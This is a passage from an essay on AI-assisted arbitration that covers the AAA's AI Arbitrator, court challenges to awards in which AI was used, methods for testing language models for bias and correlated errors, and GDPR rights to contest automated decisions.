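Once she has the award, she has 10 business days to ask for corrections of clerical, typographical and calculation errors, which don't include an overlooked email. If she and the contractor had agreed at the start that the award would be advisory, she could have ignored it and brought her claim elsewhere. But she would have had to want this before anything had gone wrong.

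### Consent, human control and price

The association's main defence is consent. Under Rule 2, both parties agree by choosing the service that the AI will make a preliminary decision and that a human will review, revise and finalise it. Mayer Brown reports that a speaker for the association said "no one can force you to do it." This consent is better than most in arbitration because each side confirms its choice after the dispute has arisen. It would mean less in consumer or employment cases, where one side usually writes the terms.

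A second defence is that a human controls the result. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* describes the service as a supervised workflow and rejects the label "robot judge". The parties also learn more during the case than in ordinary arbitration. A human arbitrator doesn't normally show the parties his notes, so if he overlooks Exhibit 14, they find out from the award or not at all. The subcontractor could at least correct a summary. This seems a stronger argument for the service than human sign-off, because it doesn't depend on how carefully the human reads.

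The association says the AI arbitrator cuts costs by 35–45%, but in a $40,000 case, a full procedure for challenging the AI could use up much of that saving. The time saved is less clear. Bloomberg Government reported the association's estimate that cases would take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a reduction of 40–50%, but the association's web page now gives 20–25%. The rules also allow for a slower case. If both sides use all their time, the initial response and three rounds of filing take 40 business days and the award another five, a total of nine weeks without the feedback stage, any extensions or a counterclaim.

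Critics doubt that human review will catch enough errors. Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* argues that the safeguard depends on how actively arbitrators examine the underlying file. Pomerantz noted that the arbitrator has to read the documents to know whether the AI has understood them. Reading them gives up part of the saving, but an arbitrator who relies on the draft may never learn that Exhibit 14 exists unless the subcontractor points to it in a comment. The association's web page doesn't give a figure for how often arbitrators change the outcome in the AI's draft.

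Consent to a decision-maker also doesn't extend to faults that nobody knew about. Under the Model Law, a party can challenge even an arbitrator it helped to appoint if it learned the reason for the challenge after the appointment. The association applies this principle to the human arbitrator, who must keep making disclosures until the case ends, but it treats consent to the AI as final unless both parties change their minds.

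How much this matters depends on the fault. Anyone who chooses an AI arbitrator knows that software makes mistakes, so the subcontractor arguably accepted the risk that it would omit an exhibit, but not the risk that it would consistently favour contractors, because she had no way to know about that. Proving such a bias is a separate and difficult problem.

The association also points to its own standards for AI. Its letter opposing California's bill on AI in arbitration, reproduced in the Assembly committee's analysis, lists six areas: ethical and human-centred values, privacy and security, accuracy and reliability, explainability and transparency, accountability, and adaptability. Its guidance tells arbitrators to exercise independent judgment, check AI outputs against trusted sources and disclose the tools they use. The association has an AI governance committee, and says in its *AI Arbitrator*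 video on guardrails and oversight that it evaluates the system for reliability and possible bias.

These are sensible commitments, but the association decides when and how to test the system, and a party can't start an inspection in her own case. An omitted exhibit is a failure of accuracy, yet the arbitration rules provide no remedy for it, and they exempt the association and the human arbitrator from liability for anything they do or fail to do in connection with the case.

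### Asking a court to set the award aside

The subcontractor can still go to court, but the *Federal Arbitration Act* of 1925 gives her little to work with. Section 10 allows a court to set aside an award on four grounds:

1. Somebody obtained the award by corruption, fraud or undue means.
2. An arbitrator was evidently partial or corrupt.
3. The arbitrators committed misconduct that harmed a party, such as refusing to hear material evidence.
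4. The arbitrators exceeded their powers, or used them so imperfectly that they made no final and definite award.

The Supreme Court held in *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008) that parties can't add to these grounds by contract. An ordinary mistake of fact or law is not one of them, and courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning, as the law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government. A party has three months from receiving the award to challenge it.

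The third ground comes closest to the subcontractor's complaint, but an arbitrator who accepted her file and overlooked an email in it has not refused to hear evidence. Under the fourth, she could argue that the human signed without reviewing anything, since she agreed only to a preliminary decision by the AI. To prove it, she would want to compare the award with the draft and question the arbitrator, but the rules forbid her to call the arbitrator as a witness. She can ask for copies of case documents, but the association decides which of them are confidential.

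The first American test of these grounds involved a human arbitrator accused of secretly using ChatGPT in an ordinary AAA case. A consumer named LaPaglia had lost to Valve, which runs the game store Steam. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the arbitrator issued his award 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas and New Year holidays. In April 2025, LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set the award aside on the third and fourth grounds. He alleged that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and had wanted to finish before a trip.

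His better evidence came from the award, which contained claims that neither side had made. One was that the children's game Roblox had done well with "horror elements", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025). A law clerk had also asked ChatGPT whether an AI had written the Roblox paragraph, and ChatGPT replied that this seemed likely, but that answer is worth very little. Valve called the answer LaPaglia's only evidence and pointed out that his lawyer in the arbitration had been in trouble for filing citations that an AI had made up.

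On 9 December 2025, the court dismissed the petition without deciding who was right, because the dispute did not meet the $75,000 threshold for a federal case of this type. De Carvalho and Unikowsky (2025) explain in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that federal courts have had only limited jurisdiction over requests to confirm or set aside awards since *Badgerow v. Walters* (2022). A petitioner must show a basis for federal jurisdiction in the request itself, not in the original dispute. A $40,000 claim would also fall below the threshold, so the subcontractor would probably have to go to a state court.

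In August 2025, an arbitrator in Quebec rejected a claim against a health authority by ARIHQ (an association of residential-care providers) and a co-claimant. According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, his award cited three court cases, an article and an arbitral award, none of which existed. Following a challenge, the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award on 22 April 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes this as apparently the first time a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award.

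The court found that the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power" by resting his reasoning on invented sources, as quoted in *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026). It did not object to AI as such, according to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*. The judge gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026), so more than eight months after the award, they again needed someone to decide the claimants' case.

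American courts may be less receptive. Horton doubts that a hallucinated citation would be enough by itself under the federal Act. The Quebec claimants were also lucky that anyone can look up a case and find that it doesn't exist. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how a party could detect excessive reliance on AI without such an obvious sign. Good software makes detection harder, because an arbitrator who signs a fluent draft with real citations leaves little evidence of how much he read.

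Under a California law signed on 30 September 2026, an arbitrator "shall not delegate any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). Arbitrators must also tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record and, as far as practical, let them comment. If the arbitrator in the Valve case did get his facts from ChatGPT, that duty would have given LaPaglia a chance to object before the award. The law will probably take effect on 1 January 2027.

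It is unclear whether the AI Arbitrator can operate under this law. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concluded that an earlier version would keep it out of California-based arbitrations. The legislature later dropped some of the strictest language, including a ban on giving AI any task that could influence a decision, but kept the ban on delegation. The association can reply that only the human decides the case, but its rules make that harder to argue because they have the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI.

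The association might also argue that the federal Act overrides the state's ban. Horton thinks a categorical ban on AI in arbitration would risk being overridden, because the Supreme Court doesn't let states interfere with arbitration's fundamental attributes. Even if the ban survives, the new section on arbitrators contains no penalty and no procedure for stopping a case. A Californian subcontractor who cited it during the arbitration would depend on the association to act. If the association didn't, she would have to wait for the award and then argue that the arbitrator had exceeded his powers.

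## Proving that a language model is biased and finding a replacement

The drywall subcontractor could have the human arbitrator removed, but she had no way to object to the software that left out her email. If the American Arbitration Association let her object to the software on the same grounds as to a person, she would have to work out what a conflict of interest or a closed mind could mean in a program that owns nothing and has no relatives, and then find a way to prove that the software had one.

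### What the human grounds could mean for a model

A language model's developer might gain from an award, even though the model itself would not. For example, the contractor could be the developer's subsidiary or could be building its data centres. The developer could also bias the results, because it controls the model's training and decides which version to release. The strict rule on US federal judges' financial interests would suit language models, because the subcontractor could prove a financial tie from contracts and company records without running the model. The rule would need a limit, because a few developers supply a large part of the economy, and hardly any model could be used to decide a commercial dispute if every customer counted as a tie.

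Prejudgment is harder to define because training leaves a model with something like an opinion on almost every subject. Human judges also have opinions about the law, and nobody removes them for that. It should count against a model if its result stays the same when the decisive facts or the governing law change, or if it measurably favours one kind of litigant, such as contractors.

Unfitness rarely gets a human removed mid-case, but it may be the easiest ground to apply to software, because anyone with access to a model can measure how well it handles a type of evidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that models tested on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal tended to cite irrelevant or non-existent provisions. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark based on Korean court work, counts omission as a separate failure, because a model that invents nothing can still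 leave out a fact or precedent on which the legal standard depends. The missing email is an omission of this kind. Under the Model Law, a party can already challenge an arbitrator who lacks qualifications the parties agreed on, so a contract could set a minimum score on a task such as reading scanned invoices.

### Running the same case again

She can use records to prove that the model has a connection to a party or a low score, but she needs an experiment to prove that it leans toward one side. She could have the model decide her case hundreds of times with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a person. Other people could then examine the results, as the Model Law's "justifiable doubts" test requires.

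1. Fix the system. The tester uses the model version, instructions and settings from the real case.
2. Run the original file many times and record how often each side wins.
3. Change one feature that should not matter, such as a company's name, the order of the briefs or the writing style, and run the new file equally often. (Researchers have tried stranger things. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) varies the presiding judge's religion and savings.)
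4. Subtract the changes that happen anyway when the tester sends an identical file twice.
5. Make a harmless change of similar size, as a control.
6. Repeat the test on other files, to find out whether the effect is peculiar to this one.

The fourth step matters because models often give different answers to the same question. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, cite research in which some models answered the same legal question inconsistently in up to half of the queries, even with the randomness setting at zero. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, correct for this by sending every original prompt twice. If swapping the briefs reverses 12 verdicts in 100 and resending the same file reverses 7, only the difference of 5 is evidence of an order effect.

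The same study shows why a control helps. Some of its tests used decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. Some of the models' verdicts changed when a note said the answer's author was, for example, a refugee, but about as many changed when the note said "software engineer". Without that control, a tester could have mistaken a reaction to any extra sentence for prejudice.

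Some suspicions can't be tested this way. The subcontractor can't swap roles with the contractor and keep the facts the same, because the facts include who did the work. She could instead write mirror-image disputes in which a contractor claims unpaid money on equally good evidence, and compare how often each side wins. This is weaker proof, since the other side will deny that the cases are equally good. Even changing only a name may change what the model assumes about the parties, because it fills in missing context. It may, for example, assume that one company is larger.

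### How many runs a small difference needs

Let p₁ be the subcontractor's chance of winning with the original file and p₂ her chance with the altered one. A standard approximation for the number of runs needed on each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If she wins 50% of the time with one file and 55% with the other, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 runs per version and 3,120 in all.

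| Her chance of winning, original and altered file | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 90 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 52% | 9,800 |

This needn't be expensive. The five 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand judgments, so 3,120 runs would cost between $1 and $23. Those judgments involved short texts, and judging a full case file would cost considerably more.

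The more features a tester tries, the more likely she is to find an apparent bias by chance. If she tests ten features that make no difference, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is about 40%, so she should say in advance what she is testing or apply a stricter threshold. A very large test can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. Lukassen and colleagues call a difference a bias only when the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above 5 changed verdicts in 100. A removal rule would need a similar minimum, because without one nearly every model would fail.

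Thousands of runs on a single file also don't show how the model would decide other files. Posner and Saran accept that repeated runs are closer to questioning one person many times than to questioning many people. This matters less for a challenge in a single case than for research, because the one "person" is the decision-maker the party wants to remove.

### What the experiments have found

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that two other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. A military leader was appealing his conviction for aiding war crimes. In two of the four versions he was remorseful and had worked for reconciliation, and in the other two he was unrepentant and mocked the tribunal. For each portrayal, the precedent in the file supported the conviction in one version and a reversal in the other. GPT-4o decided each version 25 times.

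When precedent supported the conviction, the judges upheld it every time for the unrepentant defendant but only 40% of the time for the remorseful one. GPT-4o upheld it in 24 of 25 runs for one defendant and all 25 for the other. Across both precedents, GPT-4o's rulings differed by 6 percentage points between the two defendants, which was not statistically significant. This is limited evidence of neutrality, because 50 runs per defendant would reliably detect only a gap of about 20 points or more.

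Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o had a different bias, towards affirming the lower court, because it upheld about three quarters of the convictions even when the precedent supported reversal. An appellant would have good reason to object to such a bias.

GPT-4o's result on sympathy did not hold for every newer model. In eight follow-up tests, models received the full documents, whereas GPT-4o had received summaries of the longest ones. Four of the eight tests showed a sympathy effect, though in one of these, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the sympathetic defendant did worse. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o's summaries left out the sympathy cues. But they also say the cues were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full, so differences between the models seem at least as likely an explanation.

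GPT-4o also showed a significant sympathy effect when the researchers asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge. The effect was again to the sympathetic defendant's disadvantage. A test that uses the wrong instructions could therefore miss a real bias or find one in a fair system.

*Silicon Formalism* uses a more ordinary dispute. Two friends from one state have a car accident in another, and the court must choose which state's law governs the damages. Kansas law (as it stood in the case file) caps damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, and Nebraska law doesn't, so the choice decides whether the injured woman can receive the full $750,000. Wyoming courts apply the law of the place of the accident. South Dakota courts apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which the experiment took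 to be the friends' home state. By this standard, 61 federal judges followed the law 52% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro did too.

Older models did worse. GPT-4.1 scored 50%, because it was right every time under South Dakota's approach and wrong every time under Wyoming's. It apparently chose the home state's law whatever the governing rule was, which is close to prejudgment. GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama 4 models tended to avoid the damages cap, as the human judges did. A defendant in an injury case could fairly say they leaned towards plaintiffs, although none of the eight models favoured a party for being more sympathetic. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer, so some of the human "errors" may have been legitimate judgment.

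The order in which a model reads two texts used to be a serious problem and is now a minor one for newer models, except some cheaper ones. Lukassen and colleagues asked models which of two answers to a question was better, then swapped the order of the answers. Beyond the changes caused by resending the same prompt, the swap changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for two models from 2024, and at most 6 in 100 for five models from 2026. It still changed up to 24 in 100 for the cheaper decision models. Removing a model for this fault would be excessive, because a tester can run the case in both orders and average the results.

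Writing style remains a weakness. All five of the 2026 language models turned against a better answer when the researchers padded it with extra words, and an emotional tone still changed verdicts. Among the decision models, rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut typical accuracy from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone probably doesn't explain the whole drop. If the effect carries over to legal briefs, it would hurt people who write their own angry submissions more than people with a lawyer.

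In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had four models write arguments for both sides of 15 cases on which real appeal judges had split. Twenty model configurations then judged the arguments in about 24,000 trials. Each writer argued a randomly assigned side, so a judge indifferent to the writing would have given each of them half the wins. The strongest writer beat the weakest in between 63% and over 90% of trials, depending on the judge. The gap stayed about as wide when the writers also received a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. It is hard to call this bias, since a judge should respond to a better argument, but when one writer beats another in 90% of trials, the choice of writer matters more than the case.

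A model may also be a poor judge of other models from the same developer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used each developer's most accurate model to grade other models. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer. They didn't need to recognise those models to do this, because a grader will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would give the same answer itself, and models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes. A developer's model would therefore be a bad choice to decide whether that developer's chatbot had misled a customer, even if no one had instructed it to protect the company.

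### Whether human judges would pass the same test

People are biased too, but their bias is harder to test. A judge who has decided a case remembers it, so researchers had to compare different judges who saw different versions. Sympathy affected those 31 judges far more than it affected GPT-4o. None of them mentioned it in their written reasons, so a litigant who read the reasons would have found no sign of it. A model's reasons are no more revealing, but the model can be rerun on the same case, which makes it much easier to test.

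This is a good argument for preferring a model that has passed a test. It gives little support to a model that nobody outside the company has tested, which is in much the same position as the judge. It also doesn't justify keeping a model after a party has found a bias in it. Courts remove a judge with a known conflict of interest from a case even though other judges have hidden ones.

There is also disagreement about what a model should be compared with. In *Judge AI*, GPT-4o's decisions resembled those of law students who had taken part in a version of the same experiment. Posner and Saran conclude that it was probably a worse judge than professional judges, who may depart from the rules to avoid unjust results. But experienced judges can be better than students overall and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's charm. For a party in a pending case, the relevant comparison is how well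 the model and human judges ignore irrelevant facts, because she is entitled to a decision that doesn't depend on them, whether a person or a model makes it.

### Why a second model may repeat the mistake

If the challenge succeeds, another decision-maker has to take over the case. A second copy of the same model would have the same fault. A model from another developer is the natural alternative, but it helps only if the two models make mistakes on different cases.

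Suppose each model errs with probability e, and let c be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always err together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models err at once. With equal error rates it becomes e² + c·e(1 − e). Dividing by e gives the chance that the second model errs on a case, given that the first one did:

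e + c(1 − e)

With e = 0.1 and c = 0.5, a party who has shown that the first model got her case wrong would have a 55% chance (0.1 + 0.45) of getting the same wrong result from the second. If the models' errors were independent, the chance would be 10%.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for good models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three developers. When asked to choose the better of two responses, the models were right 91–93% of the time, so e is about 0.08 and the formula gives 60%. On a second set of comparisons, they were right only 71% of the time and the correlation was 0.60, so the formula gives 72%.

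Choosing a model from another developer helps less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 among three of Google's. Gorbett and colleagues found a lower correlation between model families than within them, 0.26 against 0.36 by one method. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and by another method that share rose.

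An older or smaller model is more independent. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models, which anyone can download, was 0.07. But the small models were wrong 34% of the time, against 11% for the leading ones. After adjusting the formula for these unequal error rates, the chance that a small model repeats a given mistake is about 43%, compared with 48% for a leading model from another developer. Choosing the small model therefore lowers the chance of a repeated mistake by only five percentage points, and makes the replacement about three times as likely to be wrong overall.

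Other studies instead measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that this happened 60% of the time on one set of multiple-choice questions (random choice would give 33%) and 42% of the time on another (random choice would give 13%). More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different developers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found shared and confident mistakes between GPT-4.1 and Claude models, though on only 46 questions. In a dispute with only two possible outcomes, there is only one wrong answer, so two mistaken models always agree.

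A panel of models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and estimated that together they carried as much information as 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested failed the same 5.2% of the mathematics problems, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those problems.

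Part of this correlation could be an artefact, since some questions are hard for every model. However, Hossain and colleagues used the small models' errors to adjust for difficulty, and the correlation between the leading models barely changed on the main set. A more serious limitation is that these are benchmark questions, and nobody has measured c on a large number of arbitrations.

A replacement can lack a particular bias even if it shares the first model's general errors. In *Judge AI*, Llama 4 Scout showed a sympathy effect and Gemini 3 Pro didn't. It is sensible to give any candidate the paired test that the first model failed before the candidate takes over, rather than rely on a different brand name. A pass would show only that the candidate lacks this one bias.

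The other possible replacement is a person. People also make similar mistakes to each other, but by Kohli's measure, human annotators judging the same sentences counted as 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 for the models. The rule of necessity gives no reason to keep a biased model if a person can take over.

### The access a party would need

The subcontractor would need the exact model version, settings and instructions to run these tests. Changing the instructions was enough to produce a sympathy effect in GPT-4o, so a public chatbot built on the same model is not a substitute. She would also need the file as the model received it, including any summaries the model had made, and its original outputs. The operator would have to allow thousands of runs and keep the version available until the challenge ends. To check for a conflict of interest, the subcontractor would need a list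 of the developer's ties to the parties, because test runs cannot reveal them.

If the system produces probabilities, they would also help, because they can show a tester the effect of an irrelevant cue even when the verdict stays the same. Lukassen and colleagues found that under several such cues, including a claimed majority opinion, a typical decision model kept its verdict but changed its probability by more than ten points on about a fifth of the prompts.

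She could also look for contradictions, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues give models a claim and its opposite in separate prompts. If the model accepts both that the site manager approved the extra work and that he didn't, it must be wrong about one of them. The test misses cases where the model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

Permission is a bigger obstacle than time. At the speeds Lukassen and colleagues measured, running 3,120 short judgments one after another would take two to five hours. Full case files would take longer, but probably still fit within the 15 to 30 days that arbitration rules commonly allow for challenging a person. The AI Arbitrator's rules give a party none of this access, so she can't start without the operator's consent or a court order.

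A good reason not to give the parties unlimited access early in the case is that one of them could run a hundred drafts of her brief through the real system and file the one that wins most often. The trials by Suttle and Lillis suggest that this could help her a lot. The tests could begin only after both sides have made their last submissions, or a neutral expert could run them at any stage. Each side would tell the expert which features to vary, but neither would see how the model responds to its draft arguments.

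## The right to contest automated decisions in EU data protection law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights against an organisation that uses software to decide about them, even if no contract or arbitration rule mentions such rights. The GDPR has applied since May 2018 to nearly every organisation that handles information about people in the EU. Article 22 deals with automated decisions, but Articles 18 and 21, which cover the use of personal data in general, are often more useful to someone who wants to act before the decision.

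### What Article 22 forbids and allows

Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a *solely automated decision*, one with legal or similarly significant effects and no meaningful human involvement. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. There are three exceptions:

1. The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the organisation.
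2. EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
3. The person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law sets the safeguards. A bank customer may therefore have clearer rights than someone whose benefit claim is decided automatically by a government office.

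The contract exception applies only if the automated decision is "necessary". The EU's data protection authorities said in guidelines finalised in 2018 that automation isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. They gave the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job, who may have no practical way to shortlist them by hand. A lender with a few hundred applications a week could hire people to read them, but it is unclear whether that rules out the exception.

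Lawyers also used to disagree about whether Article 22 bans these decisions or only lets people object to them. Under the second reading, software could keep deciding until somebody complained. The EU's Court of Justice settled this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that the article prohibits these decisions in principle, even if the person affected never invokes it. An organisation must therefore qualify for an exception before it starts, which helps people who don't know that software is assessing them.

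### Whether the safeguards come too late

The right to contest a decision begins only once the decision is made. The other two safeguards in Article 22 of the GDPR could apply earlier, because nothing in the article forbids an applicant from asking for human intervention at the outset or giving his point of view while the software is still working. He may also know enough to do so, because an organisation that makes solely automated decisions must disclose this when it collects his data, along with meaningful information about the logic and the likely consequences. But the article doesn't require the organisation to respond before it decides.

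Early intervention can also remove the applicant's right to contest the result. If an employee takes over the application and really decides it, the decision is no longer solely automated, so Article 22 stops applying. The applicant may have wanted a person to decide, but if the employee turns him down, he has no right under that article to have the decision reviewed.

Article 22 sets no timetable. Under Article 12, the organisation must tell a person within one month what it has done about a request, and it can take two more months if it has many requests or complex ones. The decision stands in the meantime. A lender can therefore refuse a loan in seconds and take a month to answer the complaint. A borrower may lose little more than time, but a driver whose platform has closed his account loses a month's income.

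### One loan application under three articles

Suppose a nurse applies to an online lender for €12,000 to buy a car. The lender's software relies on a score from a credit agency, and the agency's file lists as unpaid a €400 phone bill that he paid last year. He discovers the entry while his application is open.

His best first step is to invoke Article 18, which lets people have the use of their data restricted. If he disputes the accuracy of the entry, the agency must stop using it for as long as it needs to check. He doesn't have to prove that the entry is wrong. The agency can keep the entry on file in the meantime, but can use it only with his consent or for a few purposes, such as legal claims. It must also tell those who received the entry about the restriction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

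Under Article 21, he can object to the use of his data for reasons connected with his particular situation, such as someone having stolen his identity and run up debts in his name. The article applies only if the organisation relies on its own legitimate interests or on a public task. Credit agencies commonly rely on legitimate interests, so he can object to the agency's scoring. The agency must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override his interests. While it checks its grounds, he can have the use of his data restricted under Article 18.

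This is the closest the GDPR comes to suspensive effect, since he is entitled to the restriction before anyone has ruled on his objection. (At ICSID, a proposal to disqualify an arbitrator similarly suspends the case.) But he probably can't object to the lender's use of his data, because the lender will say it is using the data because he asked for a contract, and Article 21 doesn't cover processing on that basis.

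If the lender refuses him, he can then use Article 22 to ask for human intervention, explain that he paid the bill, and contest the refusal.

| | Article 18: restriction | Article 21: objection | Article 22: automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may challenge? | The person the data describe | The person the data describe | The person the decision affects |
| On what ground? | Disputed accuracy, a pending objection or unlawful use | The person's particular situation | None needed, if the decision is solely automated and significant |
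| By when? | Any time | Any time | No deadline, but contesting requires a decision |
| Who rules first? | The organisation | The organisation | A human at the organisation |
| Does the process stop? | Only the use of the restricted data | Only the use of the data, through Article 18 | No |
| What follows? | A correction, or notice that the restriction will end | The organisation stops using the data, unless it has compelling grounds | A new look at the decision |

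A restriction's main weakness is that it stops the use of the data but not the decision. The lender can refuse the nurse because it has no usable score, or decide before it hears about the dispute. A successful objection could even hurt him, because lenders tend to be wary of applicants with no credit history. An agency that takes a few weeks to act on his request is far too slow for a loan that software decides the same day, though it may be fast enough for a mortgage.

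The nurse could also argue that the lender has no valid exception under Article 22, which would make its use of his data unlawful. Unlawful use is a ground for restriction, but the GDPR doesn't require a freeze on this ground while the lender considers the argument, so a lender that believes it is acting lawfully will keep using the data.

If the organisation turns him down, he can complain to the national data protection authority, which can temporarily ban the processing. He can't force it to do so, and if it doesn't respond, he can go to court only after three months. He can also sue the lender, but a court may not be able to stop the decision in advance. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), a bank had sent a message about a job applicant's salary expectations to the wrong person, and the applicant asked a court to forbid the bank from doing it again. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR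 doesn't itself provide for such an order, though national law may. Whether the nurse can get one therefore depends on where he lives.

The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, whose rules countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a further right. They can ask for human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness *involves* automated processing. This includes an explanation, a chance to respond and a review of the decision. The nurse would have these rights even if an employee had approved the software's refusal, but the directive doesn't pause the application either.

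### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 would be easy to avoid if one company could calculate a score and another formally make the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, relied on this division. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it delete an entry OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but it kept the weightings secret and said its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected OQ's complaint, and a German court referred the case to the Court of Justice.

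The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also worried that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. OQ could then have demanded an explanation only from the lender, which usually doesn't know how the agency reached the score.

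The ruling also makes an earlier challenge possible. The score exists before the lender acts on it, so the nurse could in principle ask the agency for human intervention while his application is still open. But the lender does not have to wait for the agency's answer. The agency can also fall outside Article 22 if lenders give its scores less weight, and an applicant will find it hard to check how much weight they give.

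### When a human only signs off

An organisation can also try to avoid Article 22 by involving an employee. Under the 2018 guidelines, the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Amsterdam's court of appeal applied a similar standard in April 2023 in cases drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

In one case, Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that its risk specialists in Kraków had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that the human involvement was not much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not explained its reviewers' qualifications or knowledge. The court therefore treated the closures as solely automated decisions and ordered Uber to explain them.

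The other two judgments concerned access to data. The court ordered Ola to provide meaningful information about the earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" it used to allocate work. It also refused to let Uber withhold such information simply by calling it a trade secret.

The rulings make a nominal human reviewer a poor defence, and they put the company in the position of having to show what the reviewer did. But the drivers sued in 2020 and had to wait until 2023 to learn that Article 22 applied. In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because it still hadn't given two of them a proper explanation. (A newer EU directive on platform work gives such drivers additional rights.)

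### Whether an explanation helps someone contest

The Court of Justice decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer spent years trying to find out why, and the Vienna city authority responsible for enforcing a disclosure order said that the company had already disclosed enough.

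The Court held that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula isn't enough, because hardly anyone could understand it. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The Court tied this right to Article 22, reasoning that people can't properly give their view or contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

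It also suggested that a company could explain to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a *counterfactual explanation*. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of a lender that would have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. These explanations are easy to produce and understand, but they don't necessarily help anyone find a mistake.

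The software that produces counterfactual explanations typically looks for the smallest change that would reverse the result. In the nurse's case, that might be a slightly smaller loan. He would then learn how to get approved next time, but not that his file still lists a bill he has paid. Huang and Grote therefore find counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect errors in the data. A copy of the data is better for finding such errors, and Article 15 entitles him to one, normally free of charge.

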